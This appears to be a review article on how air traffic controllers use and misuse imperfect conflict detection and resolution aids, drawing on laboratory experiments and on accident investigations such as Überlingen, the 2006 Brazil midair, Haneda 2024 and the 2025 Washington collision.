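Rein and colleagues pooled 12 earlier studies of people working with imperfect automation and found that people generally did better with an aid than without one if the aid was right more than about 65% of the time. This threshold was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no statistically reliable relationship between how much an aid helped and the share of real events it caught, the share of harmless cases in which it raised a false alarm, or the share of its alerts that were valid.

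Even the 65% figure is hard to apply to a conflict detection aid, because the aid's accuracy depends on whether one counts the pairs of aircraft it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose an aid assesses 1,000 pairs, 10 of which are in conflict. It flags eight of the conflicts, misses two, raises 12 false alarms and correctly leaves the other 978 pairs unflagged. It is right in 98.6% of cases. But most of those 978 pairs were never going to come near each other, and a controller could tell that without the aid. If one excludes all 978, the aid was right about only eight of the remaining 22 pairs, or 36%.

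Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed the FAA's own conflict probe. Its accuracy was above their estimated range when they counted a large set of cases where it correctly gave no alert, and below that range when they counted none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which aircraft pairs belonged in the test. In simulations, too, an aid described as "90% reliable" may be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how many of the cases were easy.

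### How the aid's answer enters a person's decision

Detection counts show that an aid can mislead people, but not how. To try to find out, Luke Strickland, Shayne Loft and other researchers in Australia have reduced the task to a single decision and repeated it thousands of times.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 24 psychology students and members of the local community, who each made 2,400 decisions over two days. In every trial, two aircraft at 37,000 feet flew toward a crossing point, and the participant had eight seconds to say whether the aircraft would come within five miles of each other. The two types of pairs were fairly distinct, since those in conflict would pass within 1.5 miles and the others would stay at least 8.5 miles apart.

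For half the decisions, an aid displayed "conflict" or an abbreviation of "non-conflict" beside the aircraft. It was wrong once in every ten trials, and participants knew it was imperfect. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and accepting wrong advice reduced the bonus nine times as much as rejecting correct advice. Participants were told that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much larger, but not the exact ratio.

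Participants were right 89% of the time without the aid, 94% when the aid was right, and 73% when it was wrong. Bad advice more than doubled their error rate, even though they had been warned and had money at stake. The aid still helped overall. It was right in nine trials out of ten, so participants using it averaged about 92%, better than either they or the aid did alone.

Correct advice raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so an aid that was wrong more than about 24% of the time would do more harm than good. This rough estimate assumes that people would respond to such an aid in the same way.

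In this task, the participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). This suggests that it may be hard to train controllers to use a tool's good advice and resist its bad advice, because they can resist only advice they have some independent reason to doubt.

To explain the results, Strickland and colleagues used a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up separately while a person looks at the aircraft, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. If evidence for an answer builds at rate *r* without the aid, the aid can raise the rate to *r* + *E* when it recommends that answer, which the researchers call excitation, or lower it to *r* − *I* when it recommends the opposite answer, which they call inhibition.

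Suppose the threshold is 1 and the aircraft really are in conflict. Evidence for "conflict" builds at 0.5 a second and would reach the threshold in 2 seconds, while evidence for "no conflict" builds at 0.35 a second and would take 2.9 seconds, so the person correctly answers "conflict". If the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict", it slows the evidence for "conflict" to 0.4 a second. The person still answers correctly, but after 2.5 seconds. With a less obvious pair of aircraft, evidence for "conflict" might build at only 0.4 a second without the aid's influence. Slowed to 0.3, it would need 3.3 seconds, so "no conflict" would reach the threshold first and the person would miss the conflict.

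The participants' timing fitted this account. They took about 2.5 seconds to correctly reject wrong advice, compared with 2.0 seconds for similar pairs without the aid. Correct advice did not make them faster. In the fitted model, inhibition was much stronger than excitation. This matters for safety because strong excitation could produce a decision from the aid's advice alone, even if someone didn't look at the aircraft. Inhibition only holds back one answer, so it can't produce a decision when no evidence is building for either.

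As an aid gets more accurate, people seem more inclined to treat its recommendation as evidence in itself. *Automated decision aids* (2023), from the same research program, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a similar task. Participants treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but they took the stronger aid's recommendation as evidence that pushed them toward an answer. The effect was larger in people who trusted the aid more. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) also notes that people are more likely to accept advice from automation they judge to be reliable.

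These experiments differ from a controller's work in ways that limit what they can show about missed conflicts. Participants had only two aircraft in front of them, so they never had to search for conflicts. Half the pairs were in conflict, a far higher rate than in any real sector. When the aid missed a conflict, it displayed a message that the pair was safe, whereas a real aid would show nothing. Such a message about a pair people are already examining may mislead them more than silence would, or it may remind them to look. The results are better evidence of how people weigh a tool's advice than of whether they look for conflicts it hasn't flagged.

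### Whether heavier workload makes reliance worse

Two recent studies from this line of research deal with workload more directly, and at first sight they disagree.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tested 204 undergraduates, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. In a simulated sector, they accepted aircraft, handed them off and intervened in conflicts. The automation could also resolve conflicts itself, so it was more than an advisory tool. As a participant's workload rose, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed.

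The other result comes from a reanalysis of an experiment on the two-aircraft task in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026). In some blocks of trials, participants also had to remember certain call signs and press a different key when one appeared, which happened in a fifth of the trials. With this extra task, the aid's advice pushed them less strongly toward the answer it recommended, and they waited for more evidence before deciding. The advice still held them back from the opposite answer, so they had not started to ignore it.

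When participants had more to do, they were therefore worse at backing up the automation in one study but depended less directly on the aid in the other. The kind of extra work may explain the difference. To notice a call sign, participants had to look at the aircraft they were already judging, and they would have missed it if they had quickly accepted the aid's answer, so the extra task gave them a reason to slow down and look. Most of a controller's other work draws attention away from the pair about to conflict, as a radio call about a storm 80 miles away does. The reanalysis is also weak evidence that the aid directly influenced answers at all, since one of its two statistical tests slightly favored no such effect even when participants had no extra task.

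The 2025 result looks more like what happens in a busy sector, but it doesn't show that workload increased over-reliance. Heavy workload makes people miss conflicts whether or not they have an aid. Suppose that in light traffic controllers catch 95% of a certain kind of conflict by hand, and 90% when they have an aid that has missed it. In heavy traffic these figures fall to 85% and 60%. The 10-point drop without the aid is the effect of traffic alone. The drop with the aid is 30 points, so the other 20 come from the combination of traffic and aid. If the controllers working by hand had also dropped 30 points, the aid's effect would not have grown with traffic. Researchers need to measure all four figures to tell these cases apart.

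None of the experiments above tested working controllers with and without a failing aid in both light and heavy traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman compared active control with monitoring at different traffic levels in 2001, but without a failing aid. In 2005 they compared detection with and without an aid that failed, and reported workload as an effect of the aid. Thackray and Touchstone kept 16 aircraft on the screen throughout. It is reasonably well established that controllers with an aid can overlook a conflict that it misses, and that a reliable aid lowers workload. Controllers probably overlook more of these conflicts as traffic gets heavier, given the laboratory results on competing tasks, but no experiment has yet shown this with working controllers.

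A further difficulty is that participants in these experiments met failures much more often than a controller probably would. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students each met two in two hours, and the participants in the 2021 experiment each met 120 in 1,200 decisions. A controller who deals with ten conflicts a shift, using an aid that misses one in a thousand, would meet a missed conflict about once in 100 shifts. Even one earlier failure made the life-support students more careful, so someone who has just seen the aid fail 50 times is probably more careful than a controller who hasn't seen it fail for months.

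The obvious remedy is to let the aid fail only once per controller, but each controller then provides only one yes-or-no result. With the figures in the example, a study would need about 100 controllers in each of the four conditions, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 20-point loss.

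## Simulations with resolution advisories: following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

A resolution advisory, unlike a conflict the tool misses, gives the controller something to check. But the advice may arrive before the controller has a plan to compare it with. In simulations, people have accepted wrong advice even though the evidence against it was on their display. Professional controllers have also rejected sound advice, including replays of their own earlier solutions.

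### Why a suggested instruction is harder to question

Suppose a third aircraft, C, is flying at 37,000 feet and will cross A's path a few miles beyond the point where A and B conflict. If a detection aid flags the conflict between A and B, the controller still has to find a solution, such as slowing B, turning B behind A, or climbing A to 37,000 feet. A controller considering the climb would check the traffic at that level, see C, and choose another solution.

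If the tool suggests the climb, a controller who checks only A and B will find nothing wrong with it, because it separates them. Without the tool, the controller would have had to search for a solution and would have noticed C while doing so.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives a psychological reason to expect such lapses. People remember better what they have done or worked out themselves (the generation effect). A controller who lets a tool choose the instruction may therefore have poorer situation awareness (knowledge of where the aircraft are, what they are doing and what will happen next).

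The lumberjacks in the title refer to the idea that taller trees fall harder. As automation takes over more of a task, from describing the situation to recommending an action to carrying it out, it should help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found this pattern across many experiments. The accompanying loss of situation awareness was weak, though, and Wickens cautions that the correlation doesn't prove it caused the poorer performance. The life-support experiment did not fit the pattern, because students whose aid did more for them were not clearly more likely to accept its wrong diagnosis.

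### Advice that solves one conflict and causes another

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested aids whose advice could lead to a second conflict. Half of the 24 participants handled medium traffic and half handled heavy traffic. Each participant worked manually, with a reliable aid, and with two unreliable versions. In one unreliable version, the second conflict followed soon after the first, while the other left more time to react.

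Participants resolved conflicts better with the aid than by hand. Their workload was lower, and their situation awareness did not fall. The aid helped at both traffic densities, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable versions less but depended on them just as much, and their performance did not suffer.

It may have been sensible here to depend on a less trusted aid, provided there was time to correct a mistake. Trapsilawati and colleagues expect an imperfect aid to be better than none if it is reliable enough.

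Average results can also hide what happens the first time an aid fails, before people have learned to watch for its errors. Wickens combines results from two of the group's experiments, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that was perfectly reliable for several blocks of traffic before it first gave wrong advice. The aid had clearly helped them until then, but at the first failure their success at keeping aircraft apart dropped sharply.

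Half of the 48 also had a vertical display, and for them the drop was much smaller. A radar screen shows the traffic from above and gives altitudes only as numbers, so a controller has to read the labels to see that a climb would take A through C's level. The vertical display shows the aircraft and the suggested climb from the side. Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, report that the awareness it provided offset the loss at the first failure by 30%. In the same study, the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand.

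The researchers measured situation awareness by asking questions about the traffic, such as one aircraft's altitude relative to another's. People with the vertical display answered better whether or not the aid was reliable, and the benefit was larger when the aid was fully reliable. That is encouraging, because a reliable aid gives people the least reason to track the traffic themselves. An earlier paper from the group, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017), found that both the aid and the display helped professional controllers as well as novices.

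Wickens calls the vertical display a form of **transparency**, a term that covers both explaining what a tool is doing and showing the data it works from. The vertical display shows the data but does not explain why the software chose a climb over a turn. An explanation might have been less useful here, since software that has overlooked C would probably leave C out of its explanation too. The display helps because the controller can see C on it even if the software has overlooked C.

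### Finding a fault in the data behind the advice

A display can't help in this way if it uses the same faulty data as the advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether people could find such a fault by comparing two sources of data. Their sixteen participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. All knew the principles of air traffic control, but none had worked as a controller.

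Everyone used a **solution space diagram**, a circle around the selected aircraft in which each point stands for a combination of heading and speed. Shaded triangles cover the combinations that would lead to a conflict with another aircraft, and any combination outside them is safe. The triangles were based on positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main display showed radar positions.

In half the runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind where the radar showed it. This misplaced its triangle and left a gap in the diagram that falsely appeared safe. Three of the four advisories in each of these runs were wrong. A participant could discover the fault by noticing that the triangle did not point toward the aircraft that caused it. This is fairly easy with a few aircraft, but harder when several triangles overlap.

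Eight participants had an extra feature that linked the two displays. Clicking on a triangle lit up the matching aircraft on the radar display, and pointing at an aircraft lit up its triangle. The researchers asked everyone to think aloud, and counted a fault as found only if the participant named the aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar.

In complex traffic, participants with the links found the fault significantly more often than those without them, but there was no significant difference in simple traffic. All sixteen had the diagram, so the experiment can't show how much the diagram itself helped. The evidence is also fairly thin, because there were only eight people in each group and the result, one of many that the researchers tested, only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The participants also had more reason for suspicion than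 a controller would, since they knew that positions could be wrong, and six of the 16 advisories each received were wrong.

The links did not clearly change how many wrong advisories people rejected. Participants in both groups accepted many of them, and only three of the sixteen rejected nearly all. Some had misjudged the fault, thinking the aircraft was off to one side of its reported track, and concluded that the advice was inefficient but safe. They accepted it, adjusted the aircraft's path, and had to intervene again later.

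Other participants accepted advice so that they could steer the aircraft themselves. The simulator allowed this only after an aircraft had received an advisory, and ten of the sixteen participants used the "accept" and "reject" buttons mainly to take control. The "accept" button was on top, which may have made it more convenient. If Borst and colleagues had recorded only button presses, they would have counted these participants as following bad advice, when many were working around it.

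A fuller view of the possible solutions can also make people less willing to follow good advice. Participants with the links inspected more aircraft in some conditions and gave more speed instructions, apparently because they saw solutions the tool had not suggested. Borst and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for designers, because the display that helps someone recognize bad advice also shows them alternatives to good advice.

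### Rejecting sound advice

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment by Hilburn, Westin and Borst that tested whether controllers would reject good advice even when it was their own.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees who had almost finished their training, first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. A few weeks later they handled the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated aid. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the route points so that nobody would recognize them. The advice was actually a recording, which replayed the controller's own solution half the time and a colleague's different but workable solution the other half.

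The controllers preferred advice that matched their own way of working, accepting 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They also answered faster when the solution was their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Still, they rejected a quarter of their own solutions, and none of them reported recognizing the replays.

One possible reason is that they distrusted anything from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* by telling five experienced Swedish controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so there were too few rejections to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although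 the solutions were the same.

Some of these controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One said they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so accepting it was reasonable. But this makes the acceptance rate a very poor measure of what the controllers thought of the advice.

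Another possible reason is that a controller's "own" solution changes from one day to the next. Westin and colleagues showed 14 controllers, nine of them trainees, the same disguised conflict four times. Seven controllers consistently turned one of the aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned one in front, and three did some of each. When the researchers also considered which aircraft the controllers moved and in which direction, far fewer were consistent. The controllers' own accounts were also unreliable. Seven had consistently sent the same aircraft behind the other, but when asked later how they would solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement.

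Ordinary variation of this kind could explain all the rejections at Shannon. Suppose a controller turns one aircraft behind the other three times in four and in front of it otherwise, for no particular reason. A replay of an earlier solution would then differ from the controller's current choice 37.5% of the time. The Shannon controllers rejected their own solutions less often than that, so they may have had no bias against the machine and simply preferred a different solution that day.

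None of the advice in these experiments was wrong, so controllers who rejected it were not catching errors. Their rejections were not necessarily disuse either. In quiet traffic, a controller who rejects a safe turn and chooses an equally safe change of speed loses only a few seconds. Disuse becomes harmful when the controller has no time to find another solution, or finds a worse one.

### What busy controllers do with advice

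At Shannon, controllers accepted 75% of the advice in complex traffic and 57% in simpler traffic. Controllers may rely more on a tool when they are busy. However, each traffic level had only two conflicts, and these differed between levels, so the tool's solutions may have suited the conflicts in complex traffic better. Several controllers did say that when workload was high, they felt driven by the display and spent less time assessing the conflict.

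Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, saw signs of the opposite reaction. Sixteen certified American controllers handled light and heavy traffic with paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a full conflict probe. The probe could test a controller's planned instruction but did not suggest instructions itself. Each controller worked some runs at the radar position and others as the radar associate.

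The controllers trusted the probe less when traffic was heavy, although the software worked the same way at both traffic levels. With more automation, the associate looked more at the tool and less at the radar. In heavy traffic, the associate's attention returned to the radar because the radar controller needed immediate help. Willems and Heiney concluded that the tool would probably go unused at the busiest times unless the associate's duties changed.

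More automation also raised the controllers' workload and lowered their situation awareness on some measures. This may be partly because they had only just learned to use the probe. But where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated the controllers higher with more automation.

The two experiments may have produced different results because the tools required different kinds of effort. At Shannon, the advice appeared on the aircraft automatically. Accepting it took one click, and rejecting it meant finding another solution. To use the American probe, a controller had to stop helping a colleague, turn to another display and test a plan. If busy people choose whatever takes less work, they will ignore a tool they have to consult and accept advice they only have to approve. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it fits the laboratory finding that people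 correct fewer of a tool's errors when correcting them takes more effort.

### Taking over when the tool has been doing the work

A controller who has let software choose or carry out solutions may also be slower to act when it stops doing so. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* compared automation that does less than a resolution advisory with automation that does more. The lower-degree version only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to decide which were really in conflict. The higher-degree version resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both failed to deal with the same six of 30 conflicts.

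The two groups caught about the same share of the missed conflicts, but students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. Aircraft flying at the speeds of A and B would get more than two miles closer together in that time. The delay would hardly matter ten minutes before a crossing, but it would use up a tenth of a two-minute warning.

The students who only received highlighting had kept making decisions throughout, so they had practice at judging pairs when the automation missed one. A drawback of staying involved was that they also intervened more often in pairs that were not in conflict. The experiment had no group that worked the main scenarios by hand, so it can't show how much either form of help slowed people down compared with no help.

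Students trusted the higher degree of automation more. Yet when a student's trust rose during a session, that student tended to catch more of the conflicts that the automation missed. In an earlier experiment with the higher degree of automation, the same researchers had found that reactions slowed as trust rose, but the new study did not reproduce that result. One explanation for the better detection is that students who felt more trust had come to understand what the automation could and could not do. High trust does not reliably mean that someone has stopped watching.

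A resolution advisory might cause less delay than automation that acts by itself, because the controller still has to approve each instruction. But if approval has become a habit, the controller mostly practices clicking a button. Testing this would require an experiment with a third group that receives advisories.

### Making advice more acceptable or easier to check

Of the remedies in these studies, the vertical display and the links between displays seem most likely to help people catch errors. Both let people compare the advice with information about the aircraft. The evidence is stronger for the vertical display, which reduced the damage when the automation first failed among people with air traffic control experience. The links helped participants diagnose a fault, but did not clearly lead them to reject more wrong advice.

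Making a display easier to understand does not necessarily make controllers more likely to accept its advice. Westin and colleagues also gave nine Swedish trainees two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the headings that would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the full triangles for every speed. The trainees said the triangles made it much easier to understand why the tool had suggested a solution, but they accepted advice equally often with both versions.

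The triangles may still have been useful despite that result. A display that makes advice easier to judge should lead people to accept more good advice and less bad advice, but all the advice in this experiment was good. The experiment would have needed some wrong advisories to show whether the trainees judged advice better or just felt better informed. The triangles also encouraged some trainees to change speeds, while the replayed solutions came from sessions with the simpler display. As Westin points out, those solutions may no longer have matched a trainee's style once the triangles were shown.

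Personalized advice raised acceptance in the Shannon experiment. The nine trainees also accepted more of the advice that matched their own style (14 of 18 advisories, versus 12 of 18), but a difference that small could easily be chance. Personalized advice could help controllers get used to a sound tool they would otherwise reject, but none of these studies shows that it helps people catch errors. MAHALO, a later European research project, combined personalization with transparency. It used machine learning to suggest solutions in a controller's own style and varied how much explanation the display included.

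But familiar advice may be harder to doubt. Westin warns that a tool that imitates a controller's style can gain trust regardless of how reliable it is. It could also copy the controller's mistakes. If a controller habitually climbs aircraft without looking far enough ahead, a tool trained on those climbs might suggest sending A toward C, and the controller would recognize the suggestion as what he or she would have done. Personal styles can also cause trouble in a team, because the next controller in the sector has to understand what the last one was doing.

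Another possible remedy is to have controllers decide on a solution before they see the tool's, so that they have searched the traffic themselves and have a plan to compare with the advice. None of these experiments tested that order with a tool that suggests solutions. The closest was the probe that Willems and Heiney studied, where the controller proposed a change and the software checked it for conflicts. If such a probe misses a conflict, it fails to catch the controller's mistake, but it doesn't give a wrong instruction to a controller who has no plan.

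Deciding first would take time that a busy controller may not have, and saving that time may be why the service provider bought the tool.

Comparing the two solutions would also produce many false alarms, because good controllers solve the same conflict in different ways. Suppose one advisory in 200 is wrong, and the controller's plan differs from a sound advisory 40% of the time. Even if the plan also differs from every wrong advisory, 1,000 advisories would produce 403 disagreements, only five of them involving wrong advice. A controller who investigated every disagreement would find wrong advice about once in 80 checks, and might soon stop checking.

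Deciding first may therefore help mainly because the controller has to search for a solution, whether or not it matches the tool's. A controller who has just considered climbing A has looked at 37,000 feet and seen C, so already knows the problem with that climb when the tool suggests it.

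## Accidents, incidents and alert records: what real operations show

In four collisions since 2002, tools meant to help the controller failed to do so. Over Brazil in 2006, the display showed one aircraft at a level where it was not flying. Over southern Germany in 2002, part of the conflict alert was out of service and the controller didn't know. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in 2024 and in Washington in 2025, a warning appeared but the aircraft still collided. Only the Brazilian accident looks like over-reliance on software, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Records of everyday alerts, most of which had no serious outcome, are better evidence of how controllers normally treat these tools.

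### A wrong level on the display

On 29 September 2006, an Embraer Legacy business jet was flying from São José dos Campos, near São Paulo, to Manaus. Its flight plan called for 37,000 feet as far as Brasília, then 36,000, and later 38,000. But the controller at São José dos Campos cleared it to fly at 37,000 feet all the way, according to AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008). Over the Amazon forest, it collided with a Boeing 737 operated by the airline Gol, which was flying the opposite way at the same altitude. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the Legacy landed safely.

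When the Legacy passed Brasília, the controllers' software changed the assigned level on its label from 37,000 feet to 36,000. That was the next level in the flight plan, but nobody had told the crew to descend. For about seven minutes the label also showed the height the aircraft was transmitting, which was still 37,000 feet. Then the Legacy's transponder stopped working, and its crew did not notice. The display switched to a much rougher height estimate from radar, and the collision avoidance systems could no longer warn either crew. When the controller handed over to a colleague, he said the Legacy was at 36,000 feet.

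The level the controller gave his colleague matched the software's display, not the aircraft's actual level, and for seven minutes he could have seen the difference. This makes the accident the best candidate of the four for automation bias. But he also had other reasons to expect 36,000 feet. It was in the flight plan, and it was a normal level for an aircraft flying northwest, while 37,000 feet was normally for traffic in the opposite direction. A controller who had never looked at the label might have told his colleague the same thing. The false level went unchallenged, but nothing recorded where he was looking, so it is unclear whether he accepted it because the software displayed it.

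The investigators disagreed about the accident for other reasons. CENIPA (2008), Brazil's accident investigation center, blamed both the pilots and air traffic control. *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* explains that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the Boeing was built in the United States and the Legacy was registered and operated there. The NTSB rejected most of the criticism of the pilots. In a dissent that AIN quotes, it found no evidence that they had broken any regulation and said they had flown the route exactly as cleared. The US investigators' basic question was why air traffic control had failed to keep the two aircraft apart. The NTSB's *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* argues that the investigation had to examine the controllers' service in detail because they were responsible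 for separating both aircraft.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the NTSB objected that the Brazilian report acknowledged problems in air traffic control but analyzed them too little and left them out of its conclusions about the cause. Neither side was entirely detached, since the Brazilian Air Force ran both the investigation and air traffic control, and the NTSB was defending an American crew.

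If the Americans were right, the display deserves more attention than the verdict on the pilots suggests. It showed a planned level where a controller would expect an assigned one. A controller who relied on that number was trusting what the system presented as fact, which is easier to excuse than following a suggestion without checking it.

### An alert that was partly out of service

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Technicians were working on their radar system, which was running in a reduced mode without the visual part of its conflict alert. German investigators reported in 2004 that the controller did not know the visual alert was unavailable.

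The Zurich controller was working two positions alone while a colleague rested. He was also trying to arrange a late arrival at a nearby airport, and technicians had taken the main telephone lines out of service. He noticed the conflict about 43 seconds before the collision and told the passenger jet to descend. The jet's collision avoidance system then told its crew to climb, but they followed the controller. The system on the other aircraft, a Boeing, had told its crew to descend, so both aircraft descended. An audible conflict alert in Zurich still worked and went off about 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there noticed it.

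A conflict alert appeared at the neighboring center in Karlsruhe about two minutes before the collision. Controllers there tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. If the visual alert in Zurich had worked and appeared equally early, the controller there would have had more than a minute longer to act.

The investigators found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew followed his instruction instead of their own system's. The investigators also criticized the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating only one controller on duty at night. They did not show that he had stopped searching for conflicts because he expected an alert. He was covering two positions and had no telephone, so he could have missed the conflict even if he had never relied on alerts.

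Überlingen is still relevant to over-reliance because the lack of an alert that night was not evidence of safety, though the display looked the same as usual. On a normal night, a display without an alert was good evidence that no collision was two minutes away. Even controllers who carefully match their trust to a tool's usual reliability can't allow for a fault nobody has told them about.

### Warnings that did not prevent a collision

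At Haneda on 2 January 2024, the tower controller told a Coast Guard turboprop to taxi to a holding point beside the runway, and added that it was "number one". The crew read the instruction back correctly but took it as permission to enter the runway. They stopped on the runway in the dark, and a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit their aircraft as it landed. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped.

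Seven seconds after the turboprop crossed the holding line, a monitoring system turned the runway yellow on the controllers' displays and changed the color of the two aircraft's labels. The warning made no sound and lasted 68 seconds, until just after the collision. The controller did not notice it, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024).

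Traffic was building toward the evening peak. The tower controller was handling five aircraft and watching two more taxi to another runway. Just before the turboprop crossed the line, a radar controller asked to reduce the spacing between later arrivals. The tower controller looked down at the surface display to count the departures due at that time, and refused. The warning would appear on that display a few seconds later. The tower controller then turned to the arriving Airbus and to an aircraft that had stopped in a taxiway queue, which reminded the controller of a collision between taxiing aircraft six months earlier.

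About 15 seconds before the impact, a departure controller in the radar facility asked the tower what the Airbus was doing. The departure controller could see the turboprop on the runway on a similar screen and assumed the Airbus would have to break off its landing. The tower controller didn't understand the question, since the Airbus seemed to be approaching normally, and kept watching it. Like the automatic warning, the question failed to alert the tower controller to the danger, partly because the departure controller did not mention the aircraft on the runway.

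Three of the tower's controllers told investigators that they had little faith in the monitoring system. It sometimes gave warnings when only one aircraft was using the runway, because its designers had allowed generous margins for error. It could also warn about routine, safe overlaps. One controller did not normally expect to act on a warning. The tower had no rules for responding to warnings, no formal training, and no material explaining what triggered them. At Chitose airport, by contrast, the defense ministry had used a similar system with three different alarm sounds since 2013.

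These attitudes are the opposite of automation bias. They look like disuse, since a controller who had noticed and believed the warning had time to send the Airbus around. But "disuse" describes the tower's habits better than the accident, because a controller who never notices a warning hasn't rejected it. Years of pointless warnings may have taught the controller not to look for the color change, or a silent change on a screen may have been easy to miss.

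The JTSB has not settled this. Its 2024 report lists the unnoticed warning, the lack of an audible alert, and the lack of rules and training among the likely factors, and calls for more analysis. A second interim report followed in December 2025. According to Airways, it again found that the system had displayed a warning and the controllers had not acted on it. Jiji Press' *Safety Board Conducts Simulation Experiment of Haneda Collision* (2025) describes a test of what the Airbus pilots could have seen. A 2026 Japanese paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, still describes the investigation as ongoing.

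In Washington, the controller did respond to the danger. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac at night collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reproduces the analysis from the NTSB's final report.

One controller was handling both the airport's airplanes and the helicopters passing through, although enough staff were present to split the work. In the last 90 seconds he had up to 12 aircraft, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions. About ten minutes earlier, with ten aircraft, he had felt "a little overwhelmed". He had told the helicopter crew about the jet, and they said they could see it and would keep clear. The NTSB concluded that they probably picked out the wrong lights among several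 approaching airplanes.

About 26 seconds before the collision, a conflict alert sounded, flashed on the display and appeared in red in a list. About six seconds after the alert began, having finished an exchange with another helicopter, the controller asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of the instruction. The crew again said they could see the traffic, and the controller again left them responsible for keeping clear.

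Six seconds is short compared with the average detection times for abnormal events in a study of expert tower controllers cited by the NTSB, which ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The alert may not have prompted the controller, who remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan. The NTSB criticized his response, saying he should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and ordered them to turn, climb or descend. The investigators thought he had asked a question instead because it took less mental effort when he had little to spare.

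The alert did not help the controller judge how serious the conflict was, because it looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already moving apart. Controllers at the tower heard such alerts often. In recordings from the previous 30 minutes, one can be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, calls desensitization a concern. That is a reasonable worry about the tower in general, but the controller's quick reaction gives it little support in this case. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the most dangerous conflicts stand out.

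The controller trusted the pilots' assurance too much. According to the NTSB, letting helicopter pilots keep themselves clear had worked so often that it had become harder to notice when it was going wrong, especially under high workload. This closely resembles the learned carelessness that Manzey and colleagues describe with automated aids, except that no software was involved. The NTSB's findings used the word "complacency" about the supervisor, not about trust in the alert. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and had not noticed the traffic building up.

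The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) points to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The Board did not treat the accident as mainly one controller's mistake.

### Whether false alerts make controllers slower

The best test of a "cry-wolf" effect in daily operations found none, although the Haneda controllers' comments suggest one. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

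The alerts were false 47% of the time. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and they had no more losses of separation. They had often acted before the alert went off.

The result comes from controllers handling real traffic, which makes it more persuasive than a laboratory finding about students. But with only five facilities to compare, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Radar tracks show whether an aircraft turned, but not whether a controller looked at an alert and sensibly decided not to act. About half the alerts were also true, so each new one was clearly worth checking. The same controllers might behave differently if only one in a hundred were true.

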